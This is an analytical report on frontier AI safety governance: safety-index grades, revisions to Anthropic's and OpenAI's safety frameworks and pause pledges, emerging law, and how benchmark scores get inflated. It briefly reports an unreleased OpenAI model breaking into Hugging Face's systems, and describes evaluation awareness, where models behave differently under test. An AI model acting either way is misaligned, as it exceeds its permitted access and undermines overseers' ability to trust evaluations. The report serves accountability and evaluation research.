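Each of the last two editions lists "progress highlights" for most companies, but several of these are strengths the company already had, such as Google DeepMind's watermarks for AI-generated content. The table sorts the main changes into disclosure (telling outsiders something) and practice (doing something differently). The last column gives a likely reason, other than the grades, for each change.

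| Change | Company | Type | Another likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the survey | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, later Meta | Disclosure | None obvious |
| Published or described a whistleblowing policy | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta | Disclosure | Press coverage of OpenAI's policy |
| Published a safety framework | Meta, xAI | Disclosure | A pledge made in Seoul in 2024 |
| Extended its framework to manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models | Google DeepMind | Disclosure | Legal deadlines in Europe and the US |
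| Ran more internal and external tests | Meta | Practice | New leadership |
| Offered rewards for finding faults related to catastrophic risks | Meta | Practice | New leadership |
| Let outside evaluators publish results uncensored | Z.ai | Practice | Unclear |

The frameworks in the third and fourth rows are promises about what developers will do, so they could lead to changes in practice, but for now they are only documents. Even the rows that list changes in practice rely partly on what companies disclose, because the Institute cannot verify their statements and assumes that their official reports are true.

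The Institute is partly responsible for the bias towards disclosure. In July 2025 it made 20 recommendations for how companies could raise their scores "with relatively modest effort", and 14 of them were to publish or disclose something. That is sensible advice from a grader that works from documents. The theory of reactivity would also lead us to expect companies to start with disclosure, since publishing a policy usually takes less effort than changing how people work.

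Whistleblowing is the clearest case because the Future of Life Institute made the same specific request of four companies. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only graded company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and the Institute noted that it did so only after the press revealed the policy's restrictions on criticising the company. The Institute urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish theirs too. By December Anthropic and Google DeepMind had shared details, and Anthropic had promised to publish its policy. A year after the request, Anthropic had done so, Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed parts of theirs, and xAI had done neither.

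The reviewers found merit in the policies, including anonymous reporting channels and protection for employees who report that their company has broken its own safety framework. But even the best policies scored at or near zero on how the company investigates reports and checks that its reporting system works. The reviewers also judged that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Meta, for example, was enforcing an agreement that stops someone from criticising it. An employee deciding whether to report a danger would probably care more about that enforcement than about the published policy.

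Participation in the survey has also grown less than the Institute's publicity suggests. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the press release for the December 2025 edition, that five leading companies had taken part "for the first time". All but Anthropic and Google DeepMind had answered before, so the phrase may mean that the total had reached five for the first time. In July 2026 the total was still five, because Meta had joined and xAI had dropped out.

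These two decisions also affected the scores. In information sharing, Meta rose from D- to D+ between the last two editions, and xAI fell from C to D. That domain accounts for between a quarter and three-quarters of Meta's overall gain, and between a fifth and two-fifths of xAI's overall loss. The survey was only one of the domain's ten indicators, so it accounts for less, but some of the movement that readers took to be about safety came from whether a company filled in the survey.

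Developers have sometimes done worse on an indicator after grades were published. Every edition has had an indicator for human uplift trials, experiments that measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. In July 2025 reviewers praised Anthropic as the only company to have run one, on biological weapons. A year later none of the nine companies had run such a trial on the flagship model the Institute selected. These trials are slow and expensive, and the companies evidently did not think a fraction of a grade was reason enough to run them.

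Little has changed in existential safety either. In July 2025 the Institute asked every company for a first concrete plan, "however imperfect", for controlling the very capable AI it hopes to build. In July 2026 reviewers still found no explicit strategy, even at the three leading companies. Over the four editions, Anthropic's grades in this domain were D+, D, D and D+, while Meta, xAI and Z.ai failed every time. The grade only partly measures practice, but a company cannot easily earn a good one by publishing something it already has.

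xAI's record is a useful check on how much to read into a survey answer. In 2024 it told the Institute that it would write up whistleblower protections "soon", that its risk tolerance would appear in a forthcoming framework, and that it did not yet have a safety team "but interviews starting". It did publish a framework. By July 2026 it had still not published a whistleblowing policy, and reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

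### Frameworks and the promise made in Seoul

All six companies in the first index had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They pledged to develop safety frameworks with thresholds for unacceptable risk, stronger safeguards for high risk, and conditions for pausing development if they could not manage the danger. When the first index appeared in December 2024, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published a framework. A year later, Meta and xAI had also published theirs. Z.ai still had none in July 2026.

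On a simple count, five of the six have kept the promise, but a stricter count depends on what the frameworks contain. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause, and that xAI has no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. It is doubtful that any of the six has a framework with all the parts it promised in Seoul.

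Yet most grades for safety frameworks have gone up. Anthropic's rose from a D+ in 2024 to a B- in the July 2026 edition, its best so far. One reviewer wrote in that edition that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Both judgements can be reasonable, because the framework had become more detailed (it now provides for outside reviews of the company's risk reports, for instance) while its central promise had become weaker. A reader who sees only the grade would conclude that the framework had improved.

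Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- for safety frameworks. Neither has one, but reviewers gave them a little credit for signing general commitments and having safety teams. xAI, which has a framework, got a D.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates the same frameworks separately. It divides the subject into four parts:

- how a company identifies risks
- how it analyses them and turns its tolerance for risk into measurable thresholds
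- how it treats them, through safeguards and continued monitoring
- who inside the company is responsible, and who oversees them

This is a stricter test than checking that a framework exists. It also makes it harder for a company to earn points for length, because a threshold has to be concrete enough to trigger a specific response.

However, SaferAI's ratings are not an independent check on the Institute's grades. In July 2025 the Institute used SaferAI's assessment directly. In July 2026 it still used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence, but its own reviewers did the scoring. When two scorecards agree about a company, we should first check whether they used the same material.

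### Why Stanford's scores rose and then fell

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. It does not assess whether those companies are safe. For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers used public documents, and the average score was 37. For the second, in May 2024, they invited companies to submit reports about themselves. Many companies disclosed information in these reports that they had never published, and the average rose to 58.

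The average score then fell to 40 in 2025. Stanford (2025) gives several reasons. The researchers had revised the indicators for the first time since 2023, and they had added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, all of which scored in the bottom half. Some companies had also become much less open. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

Adding new companies to an index can lower its average even if no company changes its behaviour. This explains part of the latest fall in the AI Safety Index, where the average across all companies dropped by 0.28 between the last two editions. The eight companies in both editions account for 0.16 of the drop, and the addition of Mistral accounts for the other 0.12.

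Among the six companies that Stanford has scored every year, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI from second to second-last. Tougher questions could explain part of Meta's fall, but if the questions had just become harder for everyone, the order of the companies should have stayed roughly the same. Although the new questions may have suited some companies better than others, it seems likely that Meta and OpenAI did fall behind their peers.

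A company can score well on one index and poorly on another. In December 2025, the same month Stanford reported OpenAI's decline, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a B for information sharing, the second-best grade among the eight companies it assessed. Because the two groups used different criteria, a company that wanted to look transparent could choose which index to work on and then quote the better result.

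Stanford's figures also suggest that publishing grades does not steadily improve transparency. Scores rose in 2024, when companies were taking part in the exercise and could raise their scores by answering questions. By 2025, after two rounds of published scores, Meta had fallen behind the five other companies that Stanford has scored every year, so if the scores embarrassed Meta, other factors outweighed that.

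### Did the grades cause any of this?

Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, thinks the grades have some effect. He told Kulp in December 2025 that the industry had begun to take the index more seriously. By then, four of the five American companies were answering the survey, and he cited Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy as an improvement. In July 2026 he told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies.

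He is probably right about the survey, since it wouldn't exist without the index. Meta seems to have taken part in response to pressure, because Kulp had named it as the only American holdout a few months earlier. This isn't certain, though, because reviewers also noticed that Meta's attitude to AI risk had shifted after a change of leadership.

Legal deadlines and earlier promises explain most other changes better than the grades do. The July 2026 report links the newer and fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Meta and xAI had promised frameworks in Seoul before anyone had graded them, and xAI mentioned its own in the survey for the first edition. By February 2025, two months after the first index appeared, METR could already list eight companies with published policies, so probably few of them started writing because of a poor grade in December.

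Unlike the Wisconsin hospital study, the AI Safety Index has no comparison group. It is designed to cover the leading companies, and a small ungraded company is a poor comparison for OpenAI. Several kinds of evidence would still help show whether the grades changed what companies did.

The easiest study to run would be a fair comparison over time. The Institute could give one group of reviewers its evidence files from all four editions, with the dates removed as far as possible, and ask them to grade everything on the same indicators. This would show how much companies changed, which nobody currently knows, but not why they changed.

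Researchers could then use the fact that companies entered the index at different times. DeepSeek received its first grade in July 2025, Alibaba Cloud in December 2025 and Mistral in July 2026. Researchers could use archived documents to score Mistral for the years before it was graded. If grades matter, a company should improve faster after its first grade than similar companies still waiting for theirs. With so few companies, the result would be rough, and it could easily reflect a new Chinese or European law instead of the grades.

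A better design would compare practices within the same company. Suppose that the Institute drew up 40 new indicators, chose 20 at random to publish and scored the other 20 in secret. The effect of publication would then be roughly:

average change on published indicators − average change on secret indicators

If companies improved by 0.6 points on the published indicators and 0.4 on the secret ones, publication would account for about 0.2 points. A new law or a change of chief executive should affect both groups about equally and so cancel out. The estimate would be too low if work on the published indicators also improved the secret ones, for instance because the company had hired a better safety team. It would overstate the gain in safety if the improvements on published indicators were only on paper. The Institute would also have to keep some indicators secret, which goes against its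 policy of publishing all its evidence.

Evidence from inside companies would show most directly whether the grades changed anything. Tegmark's remark about internal discussions could describe a memo that changed a release decision or a passing comment in a meeting. Minutes, emails or testimony from former employees could show which it was.

Until someone has such evidence, changes deserve the most attention when they demand a lot of the company, match a specific recommendation and have no other obvious cause. Publishing a whistleblowing policy meets the second condition but demands little. In July 2026 the Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the risks of its models. If OpenAI did that before the next edition, with no law or scandal forcing it to, that would strengthen the case for the index more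 than any number of completed surveys.

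## What happens when developers write and revise their own criteria?

A developer writes its own safety framework and can revise it. It decides which capabilities are dangerous and where each threshold lies, then measures its own models and judges whether they have crossed a threshold. Outsiders may object at any of these steps, but the developer makes the decisions.

At Anthropic, two people hold most of these powers. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether a model can go ahead. They also propose changes to the policy. The board approves those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors.

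### Thresholds that move as models approach them

Anthropic decided on 10 February 2026 that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, according to the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026). The company added that ruling this out was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" setting out how the model might pursue goals of its own and what the company had done about it. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement.

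Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, because it had separately promised such reports for its most capable models. Even so, a company is asking for a lot of trust when it can barely rule out having crossed a threshold and then changes that threshold.

In a smaller case in May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the security half of ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft, no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It first put ASL-3 into effect that same month. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting around its safeguards.

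Anthropic also reviewed its own compliance in 2024. It found that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that its tests in one area were not designed to show the required sixfold margin between current models and the danger level. The next version of its policy dropped the fixed margin and extended the testing interval to six months. Anthropic lengthened the interval because the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to run tests often rather than well.

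All of these changes made the policy easier to meet, but others made it stricter. Version 2.0 introduced the threshold for AI research, and version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews. Critics know about most of the loosening because Anthropic publishes a changelog.

The new threshold for AI research shows how hard these lines are to draw. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, in version 3.4. Under the July wording, the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other sources of progress declined enough to keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic argues that the existing trend would then probably continue rather than accelerate, which is reasonable if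 the danger is runaway progress. But it also means that the same model could cross the threshold in a year when human researchers make good progress and fall short of it in a year when they don't.

### The dropped pause pledge

According to PC Gamer, Anthropic's original 2023 policy stated that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. Version 3.0 removed this commitment.

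The pledge always had an escape clause, whose history Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The wider exception was in a footnote, and many people took the pledge to be binding. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct them.

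| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | A promise to delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all close rivals can make a strong case that they are safe |
| Next threshold for AI research | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | A model that could compress two years of progress into one |
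| Protecting models from theft by states | A required standard for later models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Future safeguards | Set for two levels beyond current models | Set for the next level only |

The first row matters most. If Anthropic and two rivals are a few months apart and one rival has weak safeguards, Anthropic has promised nothing about delay, because it has no clear lead and its rivals are not all safe. Anthropic considers this kind of situation likely enough to prepare for. It clarified in April that it remains free to pause, but it has no obligation to.

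Anthropic replaced the old pledge with new disclosure requirements. Every three to six months, it now publishes a Risk Report that covers released models and some internal ones, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it calls "ambitious, yet achievable" but not hard commitments. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they were better and it could adopt them at similar cost.

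### Would pausing alone reduce the risk?

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had rewritten its framework partly because the early thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials with human volunteers would be better evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time a trial finishes.

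Anthropic's other main reason was that a single company can't put some safeguards in place alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that the highest level of protection against theft was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would have stepped in by then, but they mostly hadn't.

Behind both reasons is an argument about competition. If careful developers stop and careless ones don't, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. An invented example shows what this argument needs. Suppose that four developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is:

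1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

If one developer stops and nothing else changes, the total risk falls by nearly a quarter, to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%. The pause would leave the world no safer only if the risk from each of the other three rose from 5% to about 6.6%, for instance because they no longer had a careful rival to keep up with.

The argument against pausing therefore works only if the pause would make other companies behave a good deal worse, not just carry on, and there is little evidence about whether it would. The example also leaves out the effect on governments. Williams and Freund note that a real pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the danger serious, and could have prompted others to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the model's release would get much less attention.

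Another difficulty is that every developer can make the same argument. Each of the four in the example can say that it contributes only about four percentage points and that its rivals would fill the gap, and the total stays at 18.5%. Anthropic has some protection against making this argument too easily, because the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals already pose.

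Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the retreat from pause pledges a "moving goalpost". Williams and Freund also disliked Anthropic's update at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they think honesty about this is better than a promise it would not keep.

The old pledge also gave Anthropic a strong reason to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had might force the company to stop. Version 3.0 makes the consequences of that admission less severe, so Anthropic may report its risks more candidly. This is an advantage, but the trade-off between strict consequences and candid reporting exists only because the developer evaluates its own models. If an outside body did the measuring, a framework could have both strict consequences and honest measurements.

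Both sides have a point, because each of Anthropic's reasons supports a different change. Uncertainty about thresholds is a good reason to redraw them, but it doesn't justify removing the consequences of crossing one. The argument about competition is relevant to the pause, but it relies on an untested guess about rivals. The charge that Anthropic moved the goalposts is most convincing where a model was already close to a threshold, as Opus 4.6 was.

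### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI added its own exception ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Its framework sets High and Critical thresholds for each type of danger, and OpenAI revised it in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them. According to The Decoder, it also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as the adjustment did not increase the overall level of risk.

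That last condition may be weaker than it looks. Once a rival has released a model that helps people build weapons, a second such model may add little to the total risk, and OpenAI itself judges how much it adds.

OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrated on three areas of capability, including biology and chemistry. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

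The framework faced its hardest test in August 2026. OpenAI had found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had halted one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It applied its strictest security rules to work on Astra because the model might have crossed the threshold. In September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical.

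OpenAI's case is the best evidence that a self-imposed threshold can work. The company declared that its threshold had been crossed even though doing so was expensive, and stronger safeguards followed. But the break-in had also put OpenAI under heavy scrutiny, so it's hard to know what it would have done with the test results alone.

OpenAI also concluded that it needed to go beyond its existing framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. By the end of November OpenAI did not appear to have published one, though it had described parts of its new approach in blog posts. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any major training run of the kind OpenAI had halted. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November,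 describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and then to release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions. It would be easier to hold OpenAI to a framework that specified when the group must review them.

Google DeepMind and Meta have also retreated from their pledges to pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that some of the companies that did so now make their commitments depend on competitors. It also says it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators.

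Yet the companies did slow down in 2026, after weakening their promises to do so. Besides its August halt, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article in the Greek technology press, reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks and described the decision as unrelated to any security incident. A company with a weaker pledge may still pause, but it chooses when to stop and restart, and outsiders have no text to cite if they think it should have stopped sooner.

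### Why the frameworks look alike

Williams and Freund count twelve companies that now have a framework of this type. METR's series *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks what the frameworks have in common, grouping the companies' commitments under headings such as capability thresholds, model weight security and the conditions for halting development.

Some of the similarity comes from imitation. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, and Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled theirs on it. Anthropic had hoped for this "race to the top". But Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their promises, without adopting its Risk Reports. OpenAI added its clause about competitors before version 3.0, but after Anthropic had widened its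 own escape clause. OpenAI may have borrowed the idea, or both companies may have been responding to the same competition.

Companies have also learned from experience. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI monitored what it considered its riskiest work, but not every training run in which a model could use tools. It has since required monitoring whenever its stronger models are trained or tested with tools. Anthropic found that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid, and now asks what a developer would have to argue to show that a model is safe. OpenAI is similarly interested in safety cases, a form of structured argument about risk borrowed from industries such as aviation.

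This last change makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's work. Anyone with access can check whether a company has installed a listed safeguard, but someone has to judge whether an argument is good, and Anthropic admits that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good argument.

The frameworks agree more on their headings than on details that experience has tested. The Future of Life Institute found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. If learning were the main cause of the similarity, we'd expect the closest agreement on the tested details. The pattern looks more like imitation, or like drafting to a checklist, which the law has since provided.

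### How the law changes the wording

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Williams and Freund describe the companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for both laws and for the EU's rules. Both state laws still let developers choose their own thresholds, as the voluntary frameworks did.

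A law that holds developers to their published text can penalise them for making precise commitments. In 2024, Anthropic finished a test three days late, and the only consequence was a paragraph on its website acknowledging the delay. Under such a law, the same delay could count as a violation, while a developer that had promised to test "at appropriate intervals" would face no such risk. Lawyers will probably advise their clients to promise less as a result.

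The clearest change so far is that companies have begun to write one document for their own policy and another for legal requirements. Anthropic states in version 3.0 of its policy that it will deal separately with legal requirements that differ from the policy, and it has published a Frontier Compliance Framework for that purpose. It also notes that it uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense of the words, not as SB 53 defines it. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework and has added a Frontier Governance Framework, which it describes as focused on specific regulatory obligations.

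The contents page of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how closely a company can model its own framework on regulation. The headings on identifying, analysing and accepting "systemic risk" match commitments in the EU's Code of Practice, in the same order. Another heading uses "critical safety incident", a term from SB 53. The framework covers the same four risks that the EU Code singles out: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

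OpenAI dropped manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025, but a document it later wrote for regulators includes it again. The law seems to have broadened what the company promises to assess. OpenAI may still have been writing to satisfy a checklist, but the checklist included something useful that the company had chosen to leave out.

There is less evidence that the laws have made the promises vaguer. Anthropic's Roadmap is carefully non-binding, and the company dropped its pause pledge five months after SB 53 became law. But Anthropic had been removing specifics since October 2024, well before the law, and its stated reasons for version 3.0 are about competition and measurement, though a company worried about being sued might not say so. A better test would be to compare each company's compliance document with its voluntary one. If legal exposure encourages vagueness, the compliance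 document should contain fewer numbers, dates and firm duties on the same subject.

The split also weakens the idea of making voluntary promises legally binding. If the law applies only to the compliance document, a developer can put its boldest promises in the other document and break them without legal penalty.

### Developers as authors of outside criteria

Developers also help write the criteria that others apply to them. Independent experts chaired the drafting of the EU Code, and developers were among the many organisations that commented on it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has written guidance on assessing its own members. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI now publishes proposals for governments, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for common transparency rules and stronger public institutions that can test models before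 release.

Rule-makers need developers' help. For example, OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. Anyone drafting a monitoring requirement should know this figure, and probably nobody outside a large developer could have produced it. The danger is capture, in which the rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. This can happen even when a developer acts in good faith, because it may recommend the measures it knows best, which tend to be the ones on which it already does well.

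A proposal that OpenAI made on 30 November 2026 illustrates both sides. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company called for industry-wide capability thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that they had sufficient safeguards. It suggested basing them on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

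Here p is the probability the model gave to each word (or piece of a word) that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, while a better model that always gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5.

The measure is a single number that changes fairly smoothly as models improve, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about what counts as dangerous. But it also has serious weaknesses. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between companies and that they miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own results, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

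OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing figures it considers commercially sensitive. But a threshold based on those figures would have the main defect of a safety framework, because the developer would still do the measuring.

In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. Its own policy requires much less outside involvement. Under version 3.0, a Risk Report needs outside review only if it covers a model above the "two years in one" threshold and also omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic judges whether the model meets the first condition, and its officers, board or Trust judge the second. Employees were supposed to be a further check, since all staff with regular clearance would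 see the unredacted report and could object if the public version hid too much. In July 2026 Anthropic reduced that guarantee to at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth, though the rest still get a version with minimal redactions.

The argument about competition doesn't explain this gap very well, because a company that lets outsiders judge its safety case loses much less time to its rivals than one that pauses alone, which may lose months. Anthropic explains the gap by saying that no well-established organisations do this kind of review, and it has been running pilots. Williams and Freund reply that a firm commitment to use such reviewers would help create them.

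## Do published tests still measure safety once models are trained with them in view?

Even an independent evaluator needs a test that measures safety. Developers can see most published tests before they train their next model, so they can prepare the model for them, deliberately or not. These tests are still useful, but a good score is weaker evidence of safety the more closely the model's training resembled the test.

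A score can rise without the model getting any better in four ways:

- Contamination lets the model remember answers instead of working them out.
- The developer trains on material that resembles the test, so the model improves at that kind of item and little else.
- The developer tests many versions and publishes only the best result.
- The model can tell a test from ordinary use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently during the test.

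Contamination does more harm when it inflates scores on safety tests than on tests of dangerous capabilities. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as fixing software or troubleshooting a virology experiment. Safety tests, in the narrow sense used here, measure how it behaves, such as whether it deceives people. An inflated score on a test of dangerous capabilities makes the model look more dangerous than it is, and the developer may add safeguards it didn't need. An inflated score on a safety test makes a dangerous model look safe.

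### What memorised answers do to a score

Suppose that a model can truly solve 60% of the items on a test but has memorised the answers to 30% of them. It gets all the memorised items right and 60% of the rest:

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%

The published score is 12 points too high. An evaluator can reveal the gap by writing more items of the same kind and keeping them from the developer. The model scores 60% on this held-out subset, and the evaluator can work backwards to the share it had memorised:

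(public score − held-out score) ÷ (1 − held-out score) = 0.12 ÷ 0.40 = 30%

The held-out subset has to be fairly large. With 100 items, luck typically moves the score by about 5 points in either direction, so a 12-point gap is suggestive. With 25 items, luck moves it by about 10 points, and the same gap is very weak evidence. The held-out items also have to be as hard as the public ones, or the formula will count a difference in difficulty as memorisation.

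### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified is a capability test made up of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of a problem and changes the code to fix it. A fix counts if it passes the project's own tests, which the model can't see. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024 and tracks this kind of ability under its Preparedness Framework. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the test.

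OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws. Some of the hidden tests required a particular function name that was not in the problem description, and others checked for features that the model had not been asked to build.

That makes 82 flawed problems, or about 16% of the whole test. A model with no inside knowledge should therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%. (The flaw rate among the other 362 problems is probably much lower, because OpenAI only audited the ones o3 found hard.)

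The company had also noticed that its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning drew on the software's release notes, which named an option that the hidden tests required. Those 31 tasks are worth about six points, as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the answers and had it prompt three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns on each problem, adjusting its approach as it went, and another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. Each of the three models reproduced either the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the test, but OpenAI did not report how many items each one reproduced, so we can't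 calculate how much the scores were inflated.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and takes some of them from private code. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken overall.

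The engineers judged 9.4% of all tasks too easy because incomplete fixes pass their tests. Other broken tasks make up nearly 25% of the benchmark, so the best model, which scored 80.3%, must have passed some of those too. It may have guessed well or found the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

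The gap between models' scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro doesn't measure contamination alone, because SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are also harder. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) give this warning in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, an essay arguing that machines can never match human intelligence. They cite scores of about 23% on SWE-Bench Pro at its release and above 70% for comparable models on SWE-bench Verified.

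Contamination makes a model look better at coding than it is, and a test that rejects correct answers makes it look worse. A developer that uses a score with both errors to judge how close a model is to a safety framework's threshold may not know whether the score is too high or too low.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena measures a model's popularity, not its dangerous capabilities or how safely it behaves. Visitors ask a question and vote for whichever of two anonymous models' answers they prefer, and the organisers convert the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that the organisers let a few companies test many versions in private and publish only the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, plus another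 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

Testing several versions of a model and choosing the best score inflates the result even if the versions are identical, because every score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering the same model twice without telling the organisers. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

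The margin of error for the identical copies was about ±20 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, a company that entered the same model 27 times could expect its best score to be about 20 points too high through luck alone. Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage, but their figures are inconsistent. One passage puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions, and another at about 50 points for 20.

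When the versions differ in quality, some of the gain is real, because a company that picks its best version has a better model to sell. But this holds only if the company releases that version, and the site did not guarantee that the model on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

Private testing also gives developers material for tuning. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the questions that visitors asked on Chatbot Arena. To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, drawing 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from the Arena. They compared each copy with one of Meta's models on 500 difficult questions from the site, using an AI judge in place of human voters. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on a general knowledge test did not improve (66.5%,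 64.4% and 65.9%, respectively).

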